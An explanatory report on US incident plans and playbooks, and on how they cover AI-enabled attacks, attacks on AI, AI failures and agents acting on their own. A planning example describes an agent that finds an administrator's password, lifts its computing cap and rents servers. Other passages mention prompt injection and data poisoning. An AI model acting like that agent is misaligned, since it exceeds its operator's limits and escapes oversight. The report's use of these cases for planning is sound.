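# Government contingency plans and incident playbooks for AI-enabled attacks and AI failures

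## What an incident plan contains and the four ways AI can enter one

A government contingency plan sets out in advance who does what in a particular kind of emergency, such as a flood, disease outbreak, chemical release, cyberattack or power failure. A playbook is shorter and gives the staff on shift the steps, contacts and checklists for handling one kind of incident. A ministry might have a single contingency plan for cyber emergencies and, under it, separate playbooks for data theft and ransomware (software that locks an organisation's files until it pays). Since 2024, some governments have begun writing playbooks for incidents involving artificial intelligence (AI) and asking how far their older plans already cover such incidents.

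Most incident plans have a scope, an activation threshold, a lead body, a set of response steps and a calendar of exercises. Take a flood plan for an imaginary river town. Its scope is flooding from the river, but not a burst water main, which the water company handles. Its activation threshold, the condition that brings the plan into force, is a reading of four metres on the gauge at the bridge. Its lead body is the county emergency office, which directs the police, the hospital and the water company once the plan is active, so that they don't have to argue over who is in charge. Planners find the threshold the hardest part to carry over to AI. No instrument gives a comparable number for an AI system that has started to misbehave, so an official has to judge from incomplete evidence whether the situation is serious enough to activate the plan. Without an agreed threshold, good response steps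 can go unused while the official decides.

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) sorts the steps in an incident plan into five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. It comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA), and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps organisations hit by cyber incidents. US federal documents now say "super intelligence" (SI) because an executive order of 29 September 2026 told agencies to use the term in place of AI. The order's stated reason, according to Giella's *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (2026), is that the new term better captures the technology's "promise, potential and rapidly advancing capabilities". The order gives SI the definition that US law already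 gives AI, so both terms cover the same technology, and existing statutes and earlier documents keep the old one (Wiley Rein, *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"*, 2026).

Preparation covers everything done before an incident, including limiting what a system can access, keeping clean backups and rehearsing the response. Detection requires monitors that the organisation has reason to trust. Responding means saving the evidence and stopping the activity, which can conflict because shutting a system down may erase the evidence of what went wrong. Recovery means restarting once someone has checked that the weakness behind the incident is fixed. Reporting means telling the people affected, the government and sometimes the public.

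An organisation that runs AI systems also needs its own incident plan. *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026), presented at a NIST workshop on AI incidents in May 2026, lists nine topics that a response policy should address. Andrea Brennen works at In-Q-Tel, a non-profit that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies. Several of the topics would suit any emergency, including who takes part, who makes decisions, who is accountable for the response and who later revises the policy. Others are harder to handle with AI. Responders have to reproduce and verify the incident, which is difficult when a model can answer the same question differently on two tries. They also have to choose between watching a system to learn more and cutting it off. Brennen says that finding the cause can take weeks, and that every AI system should therefore have a "Short-Term Containment Plan" before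 it is deployed, setting out what to do with the system in the meantime.

Exercises test whether any of this works. The cheapest form is the tabletop exercise, in which officials and companies talk through their response to an invented incident. In-Q-Tel's version lasts an hour. In one of its scenarios, a data scientist discovers bias in a tool for detecting faked video while others are relying on it to judge a clip with grave geopolitical consequences. The scenario involves no intruder, and switching off the tool would not settle whether the clip is real. Such a session can show whether anyone at the table has the authority to withdraw a verdict that others have already acted on.

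### Reporting an incident and responding to one

Reporting an incident means telling others about it, while responding means acting to change its course. Different people usually handle the two on different schedules. For example, a lawyer fills in a form by a deadline while an engineer tries to stop the damage immediately. So a company can file a complete report on time while the incident continues, or an engineer can end the incident in ten minutes without telling anyone outside the company.

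The distinction between reporting and response matters in AI policy because a law that requires a company to report an incident does not by itself require any official to act. For many incidents inside a private company, a report is the only way a government can learn that events have crossed the threshold for activating a plan. The report is the first step of a response if the person who reads it can activate the plan or directly reach someone who can. A report sent to a mailbox that an analyst checks once a quarter may still help with statistics and future rules, but it will not help with the emergency. There is also much to report after a near miss, even though little is left to respond to.

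### Tool, target, failed component, unsupervised agent

In an AI-enabled attack, people use AI to attack faster, more widely or with less skill than they would otherwise need. For example, a criminal group might give an AI system a list of forty small water companies and have it write deceptive emails, try passwords and work through any networks it enters, all over one weekend. Which plan applies depends on the kind of harm, so the national cyber plan would apply first, just as it would if the group had carried out the attack without AI. If the group had instead asked the AI how to grow a dangerous bacterium, the plan for disease outbreaks would apply first, and the cyber responders might have no role. The victims may never learn that AI was used, since it runs on the attackers' machines or in a provider's data centre.

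An attacker can also target the AI itself. For example, a smuggler could bribe a contractor to add false records to the training data for a port's inspection model, so that the model stops flagging one shipper's containers. Here too, the cyber plan applies first, because the model is an information system that somebody has tampered with. But the system still appears to work normally, and restoring it means finding data from before the tampering and retraining the model.

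An AI failure is harm or disruption from an AI system that errs, breaks down or becomes unavailable with no attacker involved. For example, an ambulance service might use AI to rank emergency calls by urgency. A routine update could make the system rank strokes too low, or a power loss at the supplier's data centre could stop the ranking altogether. In either case, cyber responders may well spend the first hours looking for an intruder. The service's own continuity plan applies first, and dispatchers go back to ranking calls themselves. If several services share the supplier, the health authorities' plan for outages follows.

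In the last role, AI is an agent, a system that takes actions such as running programs or sending messages to pursue a goal someone has set. For example, a software firm leaves an agent running overnight to speed up a database. The agent reaches a cap on computing power, finds an administrator's password in an old file, uses it to lift the cap and rents more servers on the firm's account. No outside attacker is involved. This is a control incident, in which an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that break the limits set by its operator. The firm's own incident procedure would apply first. A government's cyber plan would apply once the agent entered somebody else's system, but NIST, NSA and CISA point out that a control incident need not involve computer intrusion. Their examples include unauthorised payments, messages to outsiders and the movement of physical machinery. The most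 extreme case is loss of control, in which an AI system operates outside anyone's control and there is no clear way to regain it, and none of the older kinds of plan is an obvious one to use first.

AI can play more than one role in the same incident. In a prompt injection attack, for example, an attacker can hide an instruction in a web page so that an agent that reads the page emails a company's customer files to a stranger. The agent is first the target of the attack and then its tool, but to an engineer who sees the files leaving, it looks just like an agent acting by itself. The three agencies treat such an agent as instructed by the attacker, so they do not count the injection as the primary cause of a control incident. That rule is clear, but applying it requires knowing whether an attacker instructed the agent, which investigators may not establish until long after they have had to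 act.

### How US officials draw the line

Officials at NIST have used a coarser division with two categories, which Raunak and Cihon (2026) proposed in *AI Incident Management* at the May 2026 workshop (NIST, *Workshop on SI Incident Management*, 2026). "AI under attack" covers incidents in which somebody compromises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system, for instance by stealing a model or poisoning its data. "Misuse or malfunction" covers harm from the use or failure of an AI system whose security nobody has breached.

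Under this division, the port's inspection model is a case of an attack on AI, while the water companies, the ambulance service and the overnight agent are cases of misuse or malfunction. The division is sensible for an agency that writes guidance, because attacks on AI resemble what cyber responders already handle. NIST planned to update its existing cyber guidance to cover those attacks and to write new recommendations for misuse and malfunction, focusing on harm to national security and public safety.

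The second category is too broad for responders because it includes both misuse and malfunction, which require different responses. Raunak and Cihon's examples of misuse include a state that runs offensive cyber operations through many accounts with one AI provider. Their examples of malfunction include hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and reward hacking, in which a system scores well on its task without doing what its designers wanted. The state will adapt to the response, but the provider can close its accounts. If a model hallucinates, somebody has to repair or replace it.

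The categories are also hard to tell apart in some cases. Model theft counts as an attack on AI, while distillation (training a new model on the outputs of an existing one) counts as misuse when someone does it to obtain an uncensored version. The developer might describe both as the loss of its model.

Raunak and Cihon's working definition of an attack on AI, taken from a CISA playbook, requires only that an event "imminently jeopardizes" a system, while their definition of misuse and malfunction requires that the AI "caused harm". Read strictly, the second definition excludes an agent that breaks through its limits but damages nothing, even though a safety engineer would want to know about it. Brennen's definition of an AI incident includes potential harm and would cover this case. By November 2026, NIST was listing "unintended actions" beside misuse and malfunction.

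Another speaker at the workshop, Nelson (2026), took the responders' perspective in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, distinguishing AI as victim or target, AI as deceiver, and AI as a force-multiplier. Attackers and defenders can both use AI in the last two ways, but only the first fitted the working definition that NIST shared with CISA. Nelson then asked what guidance suits an incident in which only the attacker uses AI. The question matters because NIST's guidance is for every organisation's response team and does not assume that defenders have any AI of their own. The forty water companies' written steps would hardly change, since they would still isolate the network, reset the passwords and call for help, but more organisations would need that help on the same weekend.

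It is harder to say how often each role occurs. In-Q-Tel's 2021 analysis of 169 publicly reported AI incidents, which Brennen cited at the workshop, found that 95% involved no attacker, which leaves eight or nine that did. The incidents date from 1988 to 2021, before AI agents were in wide use, and companies often have reason not to disclose attacks. In-Q-Tel's "unintentional" class also includes discrimination and user error, and many of those cases would never call for an emergency plan. The figure is a good reason not to plan only for attackers, but it can't reliably indicate how common each role is in 2026.

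### Planning for consequences

All-hazards planning prepares for the consequences of an emergency, whatever its cause. A hospital without electricity needs generators, fuel and a list of patients to move first, whether a storm, a saboteur or a faulty AI system at the grid operator caused the outage. Planners like the method because they don't have to write a new plan for every danger and can use the existing one when an unforeseen danger arrives. It also suits the early hours of an AI incident, when the cause may be unknown and, if Brennen is right, may stay unknown for weeks.

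US policy has leaned the same way. A passage in the government's AI Action Plan calls for building AI incident response into "existing incident response doctrine" and does not call for a separate system. Raunak and Cihon quoted the passage to the workshop, then asked whether the existing guidance is sufficient and whether the resulting incidents are any different.

The consequences of an AI incident are often no different from those of other emergencies. A patient whose ambulance comes late needs the same care whatever delayed it. But a plan built around consequences offers little help with stopping the source. A storm passes on its own, while an attacker's AI system can try another route when defenders block the first, and an agent that has exceeded its limits may keep acting until somebody finds every place where it is running. Shared suppliers are another problem. Emergency services rely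 on their neighbours for help, and if the neighbours all depend on the same model, one fault can disable them together. Pandemics strain mutual aid in a similar way, which is one reason governments keep separate plans for them. Governments can combine the two approaches, with an all-hazards plan for looking after people and a playbook for each kind of source that somebody has to shut off.

The same four questions apply to all of these plans, different as they are. First, which scenarios does the plan cover, and in which of the four roles does AI appear in them? Second, who can activate the plan, and under what condition? Third, what must people do, and do they have the legal power and technical means to do it? Fourth, where does the plan fall short of what a catastrophe would require? For example, a cyber plan may work well for an attack on forty water companies but still depend on the telephones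 working, the lead agency's own systems being sound, and the attack eventually ending.

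## The US cyber response plan of 2016 and its unfinished update

An AI-enabled cyberattack on the United States would fall under PPD-41, the White House's *Presidential Policy Directive -- United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (2016), which President Barack Obama approved on 26 July 2016. Agencies already handled most cyber incidents in their ordinary work. The directive added rules for the few that are too large for that, and assigned roles in advance to the FBI, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) and the intelligence agencies. A companion document, the White House's *Annex to the Directive on United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (2016), gave DHS 180 days to write a matching plan for critical infrastructure, such as power, water and banking. The result was the National Cyber Incident Response Plan (NCIRP) of 2016. CISA, part of DHS, published a draft update in December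 2024.

### When an incident becomes significant

Under PPD-41, a cyber incident is an event on or through a computer network that endangers, or is about to endanger, the confidentiality, integrity or availability of computers, the data on them or the physical equipment they control. A *significant* cyber incident is an incident, or a group of related incidents taken together, that is likely to cause "demonstrable harm" to national security, foreign relations, the economy, public confidence, civil liberties or public health and safety. Neither definition depends on who causes the event or what tools they use, so a break-in by AI agents qualifies on the same terms as one by people.

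PPD-41 doesn't assign any official to declare a significant cyber incident. CISA's draft *National Cyber Incident Response Plan Update* (2024) leaves the decision to the Cyber Response Group, a committee of senior officials from more than a dozen departments and agencies under a White House chair. They rate an incident's severity by consensus on a six-level scale, whose top three levels count as significant. If they can't agree, the National Security Council (NSC), the president's forum for security policy, decides.

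A later law, the Cyber Response and Recovery Act, gives the Secretary of Homeland Security a separate power to declare a "significant incident," a term easily confused with "significant cyber incident." The Secretary must first consult the National Cyber Director and find that other resources are likely to fall short. The declaration opens a fund that CISA administers and lapses after 120 days unless the Secretary renews it. The Secretary may consider the committee's severity rating, but the rating does not require a declaration, so agencies could coordinate a response to a significant cyber incident for weeks without any money from the fund.

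### Forming a Cyber Unified Coordination Group

For a significant incident, the agencies coordinate through a temporary body called a Cyber Unified Coordination Group (Cyber UCG). Before one exists, the first federal agency to learn of the incident must rapidly notify the others. The Cyber Response Group or either of the two senior NSC committees above it can order the formation of a Cyber UCG, and two or more agencies that normally attend the Cyber Response Group can request one. Formation is compulsory only when a significant incident affects an operator that the Secretary of Homeland Security has identified as so important that a cyber incident there could be catastrophic for a region or the country.

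The core members of the Cyber UCG are the agencies that lead the federal work, described below. The agency responsible for the affected sector, such as the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for water, also joins. States, companies and foreign governments may take part if the incident requires it, although CISA's draft allows non-federal participation only "in limited circumstances". Each agency sends senior staff and activates its "enhanced coordination procedures", which bring in extra people, rooms and communications. The Cyber UCG then sets common priorities, coordinates tasks and tries to keep public statements consistent. It escalates disputes it cannot settle to the Cyber Response Group. Once a single agency can manage the remaining work, the Cyber UCG dissolves, and a report on its performance is due within 30 days.

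Nobody commands the Cyber UCG. PPD-41 divides the work into lines of effort, each with its own lead, and the draft keeps that division.

| Line of effort | Lead | Work |
|---|---|---|
| Asset response | CISA | Helps victims protect their systems, limit the damage and recover; looks for others at risk |
| Threat response | Department of Justice, through the FBI and the National Cyber Investigative Joint Task Force | Investigates, links related incidents, identifies the attackers and disrupts them |
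| Intelligence support | Office of the Director of National Intelligence, through its Cyber Threat Intelligence Integration Center | Gathers and shares intelligence about the threat; identifies what is still unknown |
| Affected entity response | The victim | Keeps its services running; deals with customers, staff, legal duties and the press |

The military and the intelligence agencies run the response on their own networks. When the victim is a private company, the federal government usually takes no part in the fourth line of effort but stays informed. Each agency in a Cyber UCG keeps control of its own people and equipment unless agency heads agree otherwise.

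### A draft without AI

The 42-page draft never mentions AI, whether as an attacker's tool, a target or an aid to defenders. The threat it names is Volt Typhoon, a group of Chinese hackers that had been entering US infrastructure to prepare for a future conflict. CISA dealt with AI separately, in a playbook published the following month.

The omission has little effect on the plan's scope, because the definitions cover AI-enabled attacks anyway, but it matters more for the response steps. A company whose AI model the attackers are using may be able to see their requests and close their accounts, yet the draft gives AI developers no role of their own. Its closest provision says that "technology ecosystem companies" may help to disrupt attackers "as appropriate". The FBI could contact an AI developer under that provision, but nobody has agreed in advance whom to call or what the developer would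 do. CISA may also be poorly placed to make such arrangements. Geller (2026) reports in *As the White House touts its AI task force, CISA is conspicuously missing* that the agency was absent from the task force in November 2026, and that experts warned this could hamper the task force's work with infrastructure operators.

The draft is also hard to apply to incidents that have no attacker. An AI failure that takes down a network could meet the definition of a cyber incident, as could a control incident in which an agent enters someone else's system. But threat response consists largely of finding perpetrators and holding them accountable. If a company's agent entered another system without anyone directing it to, the FBI would need the company's help to stop it and might also have to treat the company as a suspect.

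CISA appears never to have adopted the draft. It took public comments until 14 February 2025, and Matthews's *Newsweek* article, *US's nationwide response plan for 'black' level cyber attack*, still called the document a draft in late November 2026. PPD-41 therefore binds the agencies, while the draft's more detailed rules, such as the rule for reaching consensus on severity, have no final approval.

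Meanwhile, the partnerships the draft relies on have changed. In March 2025, DHS ended the legal framework under which officials and infrastructure companies had held confidential discussions since 2006, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026). FDD's *Washington Aims To Get Cyber Collaboration Back on Track* (2026) reports that a replacement came only on 1 July 2026.

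### Forty water utilities in one night

Suppose that between 11 p.m. on a Saturday and 6 a.m. on Sunday, AI agents break into forty small water utilities in eleven states. All forty use the same remote-access product, in which the agents have found a flaw. At thirty-five of the utilities, the agents copy passwords and leave hidden ways back in. At the other five, they change the settings for pumps and chlorine dosing. One night operator sees a tank overfilling, blames a faulty sensor and switches to manual control.

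By breakfast, one of the forty has called CISA, one has called the local FBI office and one has called the state's drinking-water regulator. The other thirty-seven either haven't noticed the incident or haven't reported it. A 2022 law will eventually require critical infrastructure operators to report serious incidents to CISA, but in November 2026 the rule implementing it was still waiting for White House review, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026). CISA and the FBI should soon learn of each other's reports because PPD-41 requires federal agencies to notify one another, but that duty does not extend to the state regulator.

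Each report describes a minor incident in a small town, probably below the severity level at which the draft's steps begin to apply. The incidents are serious only as a group, and nobody yet knows they are connected. In November 2026, CISA changed its reporting form to help analysts spot attacks that might be linked (Pogorelec, 2026, *CISA tweaks cyber incident form to spot attacks that might be linked*). The form now records attackers' techniques in more detail, using a public catalogue called MITRE ATT&CK. In this case, the shared flaw would expose the agents once a few victims had filled in the form. The attacks would be harder to connect if the agents used a different method on each network.

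Suppose that an FBI analyst makes the connection on Sunday afternoon. Much of the plan then works as written, even if nobody knows who the attackers are. Officials can treat the forty break-ins as one significant incident, without waiting for a disaster at any single utility. The FBI and the EPA can request a Cyber UCG themselves. Through the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, its standing partnership with industry, CISA can bring together the maker of the remote-access product, the EPA and the water sector's information-sharing centre. They can work out how to close the flaw and publish instructions, which may be the most useful product of the response because they protect utilities that the agents have not yet reached.

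But the agents finished at 6 a.m. RAND's *Planning for Significant Cyber Incidents* lists rapidly unfolding events and high uncertainty among the difficulties that decision-makers face in any significant cyber incident, and AI makes events unfold even faster. Otto (2026) reports in *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks in every corner of the world* that on 1 December 2026, CISA and agencies in Switzerland, Italy and Germany were describing familiar attacks that now move faster and reach further. A day of consultation does little harm if intruders need weeks for each victim, but these agents could reach another forty utilities in that day.

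Some work can begin before then, because PPD-41 directs agencies to start their lines of effort for a cyber incident of any size. CISA could therefore be helping the first utility by mid-morning. But the enhanced coordination procedures start only when an agency finds it is overstretched or when a Cyber UCG forms, so the extra staff may arrive after the agencies have linked the incidents, the work for which they most needed help. The draft does not solve this, because it sets no time limits for the first hours. Its only fixed periods are the 30 days for the final report and the 120 days after which the Secretary's declaration lapses.

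CISA has made at least one attempt to speed up its own part of the response. In November 2026 it gave staff guidance on what senior officials need to know about major risks and the agency's ability to respond, according to *CISA outlines internal plan to swiftly address cyber, infrastructure threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

The number of victims is a separate problem, mostly one of capacity. CISA has teams that help victims on request, but the draft leaves each utility "primarily responsible for leading, executing, and resourcing" its own response. A utility with six employees may have nobody who can search a network for hidden access. Governors can send the National Guard, the Defense Department can help if a lead agency asks, and the Secretary can open the fund. The Cyber UCG sets priorities and would presumably start with the five utilities where the chlorine settings changed, but the draft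 has no rule for ranking the other thirty-five. *CISA publishes strategy with eye on the next four years* (Starks, 2026) reports that critics say budget cuts have left CISA understaffed, so some utilities could wait a long time for help.

Officials do rehearse large incidents. CISA's *Cyber Storm IX After Action Report* (2024) describes a national exercise in April 2024 with more than 2,200 participants from government, industry and abroad. Such an exercise can show whether agencies share information well once they know they are in a crisis. It is a weaker test of whether anyone would notice many small break-ins on a weekend night, because the participants know that something is about to happen.

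If the agents moved on from water to electricity the next night, responders would also have to coordinate plans that each sector wrote for itself. Michele Guido, who directs an alliance of large infrastructure companies, told Utility Dive that "no plans really come together" across sectors. The alliance is working with CISA to extend the agency's incident playbooks to cover this coordination.

### Who attacked, and who decides

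Suppose the agents ran on rented servers in three countries, under stolen accounts. A foreign spy or an extortionist could be behind them, or nobody may have told them to attack water utilities. A Cyber UCG can form before anyone knows which. But the draft lists threat intelligence and "geopolitical context" among the grounds for a severity rating, so agencies that suspect different culprits could rate the same events differently. They may also be unsure which failures are attacks. A former FBI cyber official told Matthews that Americans experienced "a mixture of attacks and outages" during one week in November 2026.

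Uncertainty about the attacker can also cause the lead agencies to disagree. Suppose the FBI finds a server that is passing instructions to the AI agents. Investigators want to leave it running so they can trace whoever controls it. CISA wants to publish its address at once so that every utility can block it, which would warn the attackers. Both positions are reasonable, and neither agency can overrule the other, so the dispute goes to the Cyber Response Group while the attack continues.

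The question of who leads a response has caused trouble in practice. In February 2021, the White House put a senior NSC official in charge of the response to the SolarWinds hack, in which intruders reached federal agencies through tampered software. Lawmakers had complained that the response was disjointed (Pomerleau, 2021, *White House names leader for SolarWinds hack response after criticism*). *How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack*, by Andrew Faulhaber, a visiting fellow at the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the leadership gap remains. CISA is the national coordinator but has no clear power to direct other agencies in a crisis, and Faulhaber would give a lead organisation such as CISA more authority. That could settle the argument over the server in minutes. But it would also let CISA, whose job is to help victims, override a criminal investigation, and PPD-41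 expressly leaves each agency's authority unchanged.

Faulhaber also proposes a physical operations centre for the Cyber UCG, because a large AI-enabled attack could disrupt the networks that officials use to communicate. CISA's CI Fortify initiative of May 2026 tells infrastructure operators to plan for such a crisis by assuming that telephones, internet and suppliers may be unreliable and that intruders may already be inside their control systems, according to Crowell & Moring's *CISA's CI Fortify Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience* (2026). The draft NCIRP, by contrast, still lists secure messaging and conference-call systems for responders among the things to arrange.

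In the five towns with altered chlorine settings, residents need to know whether they can drink the water, and hospitals need a safe supply. The NCIRP covers only the cyber side of an incident. Emergency managers handle the rest under other plans, and the annex to PPD-41 provides for a combined coordination group when an incident has both cyber and physical effects. Those other plans are changing too. The White House's *2026 National Resilience Strategy* (2026) says the existing all-hazards approach "has reached the limit of its utility", and an executive order of March 2025 called on states and local governments to take more responsibility for preparedness. According to the Congressional Research Service, the federal policy documents meant to carry out that order were still not available a year later.

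### The defence of flexibility

CISA's draft offers a "flexible structure" that responders can adapt. It says it is "not a step-by-step instruction manual" and could not be one, because every incident and response is different. For the response itself, this is a good answer to the complaint that the draft gives responders too little instruction. A script written in 2024 with Volt Typhoon in mind might have served the forty utilities badly, whereas the broad definitions and division of labour from 2016 apply to AI agents without rewording.

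The argument is weaker for activation. Agencies could decide in advance how to score severity, how to assemble a Cyber UCG outside working hours and which staff to assign to it, because these need not change much from one incident to the next. The draft's list of unfinished work includes a process for scoring severity, designated staff and offices, training, and a "concept of operations" explaining how a Cyber UCG starts up and runs. The annex to PPD-41 had set a 180-day deadline for such a concept of operations, which fell in January 2017. The agencies still needed one eight years later, either because they never finished it or because they let it go out of date.

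The draft also promises further plans for particular sectors and contingencies, and one could cover an AI-enabled attack on water utilities. CISA's four-year strategy of October 2026 lists modernising planning and exercises as a goal and gives the agency 60 days to begin reviewing its core services, according to Starks.

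## Biological and chemical response plans and the attacker helped by AI, 2023 to 2026

The US government's plans for disease outbreaks and chemical releases are separate from its cyber plan. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) publishes annexes to the general US plan for response and recovery, each covering one kind of hazard. FEMA's *Biological Incident Annex to the Response and Recovery Federal Interagency Operational Plan* (2023) covers pathogens that seriously threaten human health, whether the cause is natural, accidental or deliberate. FEMA's *Oil and Chemical Incident Annex* (2021) covers spills, toxic releases, and related major fires and explosions. Under both annexes, federal agencies mainly support state and local ones, which usually respond first.

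### What activates the biological annex

Most outbreaks end without the annex, after a state or county health department investigates, perhaps with help from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The annex comes into use when the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) needs help from other departments. The assistant secretary who heads HHS's preparedness office makes that decision after consulting other agencies. FEMA defines activation as the point when the lead agency asks the others to begin "unified coordination".

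FEMA lists factors for the assistant secretary to weigh in deciding on this request, but no fixed number of cases triggers it. The factors include HHS running out of its own resources, similar illnesses appearing at the same time in separate areas, and an alarm from BioWatch, a network of air samplers in US cities. They also include a single case of a very uncommon disease, such as inhaled anthrax, so one patient could count for more than thousands with ordinary flu. The decision is still a judgment, but a laboratory may be able to identify the pathogen within hours.

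The HHS secretary can declare a public health emergency, which releases money and relaxes some legal requirements. The president can bring in FEMA to coordinate by making a declaration under the Stafford Act, the main US disaster-relief law. Unified coordination can begin without either declaration. It may be a weekly meeting or grow into a fully staffed Unified Coordination Group, a kind of body the cyber plan also uses.

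FEMA warns that many people may already be infected when doctors first recognise an outbreak, and that the first known patients may live far from the release site. Officials may then need days to work out who was exposed and months to learn how deadly the disease is, so they have to make their early decisions without that information.

### The health response and the criminal investigation

HHS leads the medical work whatever the cause. If officials suspect a deliberate release, the FBI leads a criminal investigation at the same time. The FBI treats a suspected attack as real until the attorney general, acting through the FBI director, determines otherwise. Only the FBI can lead the evaluation of whether a threat is credible. If it is, the FBI activates the Weapons of Mass Destruction Strategic Group, a crisis team at its headquarters. FEMA runs a unit within that team to advise on protecting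 the public.

Suppose hospitals in two cities admit patients with the same rare pneumonia. Health investigators interview the patients and find that most passed through one railway station on the same morning. The FBI now knows which camera footage to collect. Meanwhile, its agents are planning to search a rented storage unit, and doctors could use the evidence found there to learn which drugs the strain resists.

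FEMA calls this a joint criminal-epidemiological investigation and lists what each side should share. Health officials give the FBI patients' names, laboratory results and the likely times and places of exposure. The FBI tells them about planned searches, stolen laboratory supplies and groups an attacker may be targeting. They need to start sharing before anyone has confirmed a crime, because a deliberate release can look like a natural outbreak.

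The two inquiries can also interfere with each other. The station is a crime scene, but somebody also has to decontaminate it. Health officials want to warn the public quickly, but they have to consult the FBI before they release details that could help a suspect. The United States must notify the World Health Organization within 24 hours of confirming a reportable event, and FEMA tells officials to coordinate with the attorney general first if the event is an attack. The annex puts saving lives before everything else, which helps with the clearest conflicts, such as whether to delay treatment to protect evidence, but does not settle whether an early warning or a quick arrest would save more people.

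### Chemical releases

Chemical incidents happen every day in the United States, mostly because of human error or faulty equipment. The company responsible usually begins the response with local firefighters. It must notify the authorities if the release reaches the "reportable quantity" for that substance. The chemical plan therefore has a numerical threshold, which the biological annex lacks, but it relies on the responsible party to report the release, which an attacker won't do.

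A federal on-scene coordinator can then assess whether local responders and the company need help. The EPA leads the federal response inland and the Coast Guard on the coast, while the FBI leads any criminal investigation. Federal involvement has four levels. At the lowest, the coordinator only assesses the incident. The second adds specialist federal resources under the national plan for oil and hazardous substances. At the third, other departments join through the government's emergency support system, and at the highest, the president makes a Stafford Act declaration.

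FEMA tells responders, in its appendix on deliberate incidents, to treat every oil or chemical incident as intentional until someone determines otherwise. They should also expect further attacks. For a routine spill, the rule probably means little more than keeping the possibility of an attack in mind. It matters more when the cause is unclear, because responders who assume an accident may destroy evidence or send every available team to the first site.

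A deliberate release also undermines some of the annex's assumptions. FEMA assumes that the responsible company has an emergency plan and agreements with other firms for help, and the law makes that company pay for the clean-up. After an attack in a public place, there may be no such company. Federal trust funds can cover some of the cost, but staff and specialised equipment, almost all of it privately owned, may still take hours or days to arrive. A toxic gas can kill people well before then, so the early response depends largely on the local fire service and hospitals.

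### Does it matter how the attacker learned?

Both annexes mainly cover the response after people have fallen ill or a substance has escaped. Doctors treat an infection the same way whether the attacker learned from a chatbot, a textbook or a former weapons scientist. An attacker's use of AI therefore changes little about which agencies lead and what they do first.

One exception is that the FBI can activate its crisis team before anyone is ill, in response to a credible threat. FEMA includes private companies among the sources of threat information, so an AI developer that noticed a user seeking help with a weapon could give a warning before any hospital could. But FEMA does not specifically name AI developers as a source, and the warning would help only if it reached someone at the FBI who could judge it quickly.

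AI could increase the number of people who attempt an attack, even if each attack looked familiar, so the claim that AI changes nothing is much weaker for response capacity. The FBI would have more threats to evaluate, and its rule of treating suspected attacks as real would take more resources to follow. Hoaxes and failed attempts would also take up investigators' time. The joint terrorism task forces the FBI leads in about 200 cities can check local reports, but the credible cases would all go to the same headquarters team.

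Several releases at once would strain the plans in a different way. Attackers don't need AI for this. In 1995, members of the Aum Shinrikyo cult made five coordinated releases of sarin, a nerve agent, on the Tokyo subway. FEMA's biological annex allows for multiple attacks and notes that the response to each may be at a different phase. It also warns that states may keep their emergency services at home in case they are hit next, instead of lending them to the affected state when it needs them most.

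Officials would have to decide which places get scarce supplies first. The 2023 annex leaves its section on allocating public health resources as a placeholder, and its appendix of outstanding policy issues includes which workers and groups should have priority for protective equipment and medicines. These gaps would also matter in a large natural epidemic, but planners can forecast where a natural disease will spread, whereas they may have no idea where an attacker will strike next.

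The plans are weakest against an agent for which nobody has stocked a treatment or vaccine. FEMA states that no medical countermeasures are available against novel pathogens, and that developing and delivering them may take "months to years". It lists "engineered pathogens with special properties" among the things responders should try to identify early. The annex covers such an outbreak and HHS could activate it at once, but until a countermeasure existed, doctors could offer only general supportive care while officials tried to slow the spread with quarantine, travel restrictions and closures.

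By 15 May 2022, the CDC had received reports of about 82 million US COVID-19 cases and 997,000 deaths, according to the annex. Private providers deliver most US health care, and FEMA acknowledges that the federal government cannot replace them if they are overwhelmed. A pathogen that spread as easily but killed a larger share of patients could also leave hospitals, power companies and the responding agencies short of staff. Under the annex, agencies rank their essential functions for such a case, which would help them decide what to stop doing but would not increase the number of nurses.

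Planners can at least build up stocks in advance for known agents. To cover unknown ones, FEMA's (2024) guidance for emergency planners offers considerations that apply across biological incidents rather than template plans for particular pathogens. This is sensible, since a template for anthrax would be little use against a new contagious virus.

### How much AI helps a novice

How seriously planners should take these strains depends partly on how much AI helps people do laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public experiment on this question. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet and 76 to use only the internet. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants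 worked without human guidance on five tasks that together modelled the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence. Researchers judged the results without knowing which group each participant was in.

In the main test, four of the 77 participants with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). This difference could easily be due to chance. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 27% with AI and 12% without.

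AI may still have helped, because so few people finished that the trial would probably have missed even a fairly large effect. The researchers calculated that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five tasks, most clearly in keeping cells alive, where 69% succeeded, compared with 55% of the other group. It also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 procedural steps that the researchers tracked.

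Hong and colleagues then pooled the tasks in a statistical model, an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74, which would mean that AI was a hindrance, to 2.62. AI most likely gave a modest benefit, and a very large one for novices using those models looks unlikely.

The participants' own experience supports this finding. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because video is better for showing how to handle equipment. Heavier AI users did no better on the cell task than lighter users. Over the eight weeks, the AI group lost some confidence that the models were helping, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped them.

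The trial may overstate the danger because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and split the work into separate tasks, so even a participant who completed every task had not carried out a project from start to finish. It may also understate the danger, since the participants were novices working four hours a day for eight weeks, and a determined group could take longer or recruit a biologist. The models ran without safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous requests), so these filters cannot explain the low success rates.

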